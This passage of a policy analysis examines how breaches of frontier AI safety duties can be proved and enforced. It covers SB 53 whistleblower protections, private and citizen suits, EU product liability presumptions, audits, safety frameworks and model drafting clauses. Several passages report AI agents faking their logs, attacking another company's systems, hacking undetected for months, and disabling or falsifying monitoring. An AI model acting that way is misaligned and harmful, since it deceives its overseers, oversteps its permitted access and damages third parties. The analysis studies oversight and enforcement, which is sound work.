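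The San Francisco Public Press found that earlier versions of the bill went much further, covering any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, and that legislators replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final vote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opposition. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said companies worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that protecting too many people would invite unfair use. Industry groups argued that existing law already protected whistleblowers, and that people would disagree about what counts as a substantial danger.

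A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before it causes harm, so the claim in the newspaper's comparison table that the act doesn't protect such reports goes too far. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53, whatever their role.

The act's protections still have serious gaps. It doesn't protect contractors, although developers often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Nor does it protect employees outside safety roles who report a danger that breaks no law, and it is unclear which jobs count as safety roles. The danger must also reach the act's threshold for catastrophic risk, so a risk to 49 people doesn't count. New York relies on an existing state law that covers contractors and has no such threshold.

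A safety employee who saw OpenAI's agents faking their logs in July 2026 could probably have gone to the attorney general safely, but a contractor who read the same logs could not have relied on SB 53. Even a protected report does not guarantee a response. The Institute points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken the law, and that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. The attorney general must publish anonymised figures on these reports every year from January 2027, which should show whether anyone uses the protection.

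### The case against private enforcement

Goldberg and Hansen wrote their paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, and are lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm that defends companies. They argue that private lawyers who can collect penalties look for technical breaches that hurt nobody, multiply a fixed sum by the number of instances, and settle with defendants who can't afford a trial. Their examples include a suit against Subway over some foot-long sandwiches that measured 11½ inches, and a woman who filed more than 600 disability suits over the websites of hotels she didn't intend to stay at.

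Goldberg and Hansen prefer to leave enforcement to attorneys general, who can investigate before suing and give a company time to fix the problem. California's Rob Bonta said in 2021 that 75% of companies that received a notice from his office under the state's privacy law came into compliance. Goldberg and Hansen expect private AI suits to raise costs, remove some products from states that allow the suits, and push customers towards cheaper and less safe foreign systems. They don't estimate how large these effects would be.

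The abuses they describe are real, but most depend on a fixed payment to the claimant for each violation. Injunctions involve no such payment, and neither do citizen suits whose penalties go to the Treasury. The Dutch figures are also evidence against a surge in lawsuits. Rijnhout and colleagues found fewer collective actions a year since 2020 than before, and no sign that foreign claimants were coming to the Netherlands. Strict entry tests may explain part of that, but they also delayed good claims.

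The defendants also differ. A small hotel settles a weak claim because it can't afford a lawyer, but a frontier developer with billions in revenue can fight one to the end. The 60 days' notice in a citizen suit already gives a company the chance to correct a breach, as Goldberg and Hansen want.

Their proposal fits safety duties badly in one respect, because it would allow penalties only where the AI was "used maliciously and caused specific, identifiable harm". A developer that skipped a required test could not be penalized until the AI had caused harm, and perhaps not even then, because the developer may have been careless rather than malicious.

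The objection is still partly right. If anyone could sue a developer over its safety duties, a rival or a campaigner against AI in general could use a weak claim to delay a release or obtain confidential test results. Allowing only approved organisations to sue, as the EU directive does, would reduce that risk.

### Which routes could act before harm

| Route | Whose loss does it need? | Use against a frontier developer now |
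|---|---|---|
| EU injunction | Nobody's | Untested; Article 88 may block it |
| EU or US damages claim | Each claimant's | None before harm |
| False Claims Act | The government's | Only if a false promise helped win federal money |
| Citizen suit | A personal stake, not necessarily a loss | None without a new statute |
| Report under SB 53 | Nobody's | Available, but the attorney general decides what follows |

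When a breach is hidden inside a company, an employee's report is the only one of these options that is available now and likely to reveal the facts. When a breach is visible in published documents, the EU injunction looks better, with perhaps a 40% chance that a court would accept a claim based on a frontier developer's AI Act duties. Neither has yet stopped a frontier developer from breaking a safety duty. They would work best together, because employees who know about a skipped test usually can't sue over it, and the consumer bodies that can sue would usually need someone to tell them about it.

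## Which drafting choices make a breach easier to prove?

The most promising choice is to make a company keep specified records and let a court presume a breach if it can't produce them. Requiring a report when a model does something dangerous, even if nobody gets hurt, also helps. Both make a breach easier to prove for an attorney general, a consumer body or a single claimant. There is little direct evidence, because the main European law that uses presumptions has barely begun to apply and the first compulsory audits of frontier developers start in 2028.

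### Disclosure and presumptions of defect

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and a claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused the damage.

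Two mechanisms make proof easier. First, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. Second, the court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

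Suppose an AI agent that organises a family's files deletes ten years of photographs. The family shows that the agent was running when the files vanished, and the court orders the developer to hand over its tests for deletion errors. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes that the defect caused the loss, because deleted files are the typical result of such a defect. Without these provisions, the developer might benefit from withholding the tests.

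If the evidence is too complex to settle the matter even after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

EU judges had already made defects easier to prove. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. The reasoning could suit software even better, since every copy of a model is the same.

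Presumptions help large claims more than small ones. A claimant with a 20% chance of winning €100,000 in a case that costs €30,000 loses €10,000 on average. If a presumption raises that chance to 50%, the claimant gains €20,000 on average. But a €1,000 claim that costs €3,000 to bring loses money even if the claimant is certain to win.

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, notes that this leaves out discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses. An applicant whom software wrongly rejected could not claim under the directive, and neither could Hugging Face, because it is a company. A frontier developer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect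 with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is a strong defence when methods for testing models are immature.

The presumption about safety requirements could still connect the AI Act to compensation. If a court treated the Act's duties on systemic risk as mandatory product safety requirements, a developer that skipped a test would start at a disadvantage in lawsuits. Nobody has tested that reading, and it would have no effect until an accident happened.

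Wachter cites an estimate of 209 to 452 product liability cases a year across the EU under the old law. If the number rises, it will be hard to attribute the increase to the presumptions alone, because the new directive also drops a €500 minimum for property claims.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have presumed

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive covered fault-based claims. Wachter explains that claimants would have had to prove the company's fault, a link between that fault and the system's output, and a link between the output and the damage.

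For high-risk systems, a court could have ordered disclosure and presumed fault if the company disobeyed. If the claimant established certain kinds of fault, the court could also have presumed that the fault led to the output. The claimant would always have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

This split would have worked fairly well for a rejected job applicant, because the rejection is both the output and the source of the damage, so the remaining link is easy to prove. That link would have been much harder to prove for someone whose bank account a criminal emptied with a chatbot's help, because the criminal's own actions come between the output and the loss.

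Even so, applicants might have gained little from the proposal. It covered damage to fundamental rights only as far as national law did, and Wachter thought this would limit it mainly to public bodies. It also excluded decisions in which a human took part, much like Article 22 of the GDPR. Wachter argued for liability without fault, or for making companies disprove the claim from the start. Either would help claimants more than the withdrawn text, but companies would also have to pay to defend more weak cases.

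### Outside audits

An audit can reveal a breach before anyone is hurt, but only if the law requires one. Of the three state laws, only the Illinois law requires an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

California has two new laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets up state certification for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Transparency Coalition says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that AB 1405 bars anyone not on the register from conducting an AI audit. Moses writes that a voluntary audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if the company is later sued. That is a sensible compromise, because if an audit settled the question, companies would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

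The Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's books. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's. But that risk didn't stop Andersen from approving them. Reputation also works only if failures are discovered, and a skipped safety test may never be.

The state could choose the auditors itself. In September, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to consider placing auditors inside large developers' laboratories to verify safety frameworks and risk assessments. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly in January on legislation based on the recommendations that followed, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

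Developers prefer more discretion. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says the right mix of assessments depends on factors such as how close a model is to a dangerous capability and what expertise the company has. That is reasonable engineering advice, but as a legal duty it would be nearly impossible to break, because a company could always explain why a particular model didn't need an outside assessment.

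An audit duty also needs enough qualified auditors. Ziosi and colleagues say in their Carnegie report that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Their "trust but verify" approach, from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), fails if nobody is able to verify.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same point about a proposal for a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate models before release. A developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. If CAISI could finish ten evaluations a year and developers released 25 models, 15 could come out unevaluated without anyone breaking the law. A drafter could instead forbid release until the evaluation is finished, but then a slow agency would hold up safe models too.

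### Minimum content for a safety framework

The frameworks that companies have written for themselves suggest why Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail as an important early choice.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. According to the study, scores were low because companies used discretionary language, which leaves regulators little to verify, and postponed details, which nobody can assess in advance.

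Those scores predate SB 53's start in January 2026. By July, five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). But the Institute found the frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and a clear statement of who makes decisions. The laws may have led companies to write more without always giving investigators commitments they can check.

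Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) makes a related criticism, that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". A stricter law could require companies to state in their frameworks, for each severe risk, which test they will run, what result would stop a release, and who has the authority to stop it. An investigator could then compare each item with what happened.

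The law can require a company to set a numerical limit, but it is harder to make the company choose a strict one. A developer could promise to halt if a model made beginners ten times better at building a biological weapon, a limit it never expects to reach. State standards could prevent that, but they risk becoming the outdated rules that AEI warns about. A compromise is to make companies publish their limits in the same format, so that an unusually loose one stands out.

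### Reporting what a system did

SB 53 requires reports mostly after death, injury or very large damage. A law can instead require a report when a system does something specific, such as entering a computer network without permission.

The events of summer 2026 support this approach. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other companies that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The executive order says some AI agents had hacked other companies undetected for months, and it asks for a new definition covering loss of control. A reporting duty can't reveal incidents a company hasn't noticed, but once companies began looking, it could have shown the state a pattern sooner.

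A breach is easier to prove when the law defines its terms precisely. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials still hadn't settled what counts as a reportable incident. "Entered a network without permission" is easier to check against computer logs than "materially increased catastrophic risk".

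Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover more than frontier models. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on ordinary local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A law that covers only the largest models could miss such an attack.

### Rewriting a vague duty

Suppose a law says only that "a developer must implement appropriate measures against severe risk." To prove a breach, an enforcer would have to show which measures were appropriate at the time and that the company did not take them. The company would hire experts to dispute which measures were appropriate, and it would hold the evidence of what it did. Each of the invented clauses below removes part of that burden.

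| Addition | Possible wording | What the enforcer then has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Records | "Before first using a model, including internally, the developer must record the severe risks it assessed, its tests and their results, the limit at which it would stop, and who approved the decision. It must keep these records for five years." | An item is missing, or the company passed its own limit |
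| Reporting trigger | "The developer must report within 72 hours of learning that a model entered a system without permission, left its assigned environment, or disabled or falsified monitoring, whether or not anyone was harmed." | The event happened, the developer knew, and no report arrived in time |
| Presumption | "If the developer cannot produce a required record within 14 days of a request, the court shall presume that it did not take the measure, unless the developer proves otherwise." | Somebody asked for the record and did not get it |
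| Second enforcer | "If the attorney general neither acts on a complaint nor publishes reasons within 90 days, an approved organisation may ask a court to order compliance." | The same breach, using the same records |

The records clause replaces part of an argument between experts with a comparison of documents. Its main weakness is that a company could fill in every item and still run useless tests, so the law should keep the original sentence about appropriate measures. British banks learned in the PPI case that following every detailed rule did not excuse them from the general Principles, and the same should apply to developers. Because the clause names topics and not particular tests, it should go out of date more slowly. Staff may also write less candidly if they expect a prosecutor to read their notes, and the clause can't fully prevent that.

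Under the reporting clause, nobody has to prove injury or argue about how much the risk rose. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would have qualified on all three grounds. The drawback is that the clause could produce many reports. If a developer's agents carried out two million tasks a day and one in 500,000 set off the trigger, the state would receive about 1,460 reports a year from that company alone. The law could keep the 72-hour deadline for events that affect outsiders and accept a monthly list of the rest.

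As in California, the clock starts only when the developer learns of an event. Adding "or should have known" would keep developers from gaining time through poor monitoring, but it would also reintroduce a principle-based test, and experts would again argue about what good monitoring would have caught.

The presumption matters most when a record would be damaging. Suppose a breach carries a $50 million penalty, and the company has an 80% chance of paying it if the record exists but a 20% chance if it doesn't. The company would pay $40 million on average with the record and $10 million without it, so it saves $30 million by having no record. If the presumption raises the chance of paying without a record to 90%, the company would pay $45 million on average without one and does better to keep it.

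That clause would sometimes punish a company that took every precaution and lost the file. Letting the developer prove its case in other ways, such as through backups or employees' testimony, reduces this unfairness. It also gives a dishonest company a reason to invent records, so the law would need a serious penalty for false ones. Auditors and protected employees would be most likely to expose them.

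The second enforcer makes it more likely that somebody will try to prove a breach, though it doesn't make any fact easier to prove. If the attorney general pursued 20% of well-founded complaints and approved organisations took up a quarter of the rest, the share pursued would double to 40%. An organisation would need the records to succeed, so courts would need the power to order confidential disclosure, as they have under the Product Liability Directive. Even then, test results could leak to people who want to misuse a model, and a weak case could delay a safe release. Allowing organisations to seek only a court order, not damages, should discourage cases brought for money.

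A company could satisfy all four additions while relying on a poor test. The enforcer would still need experts to prove that the test wasn't "appropriate", but those experts would have the company's results, its stated limit, and the name of the person who approved the release.
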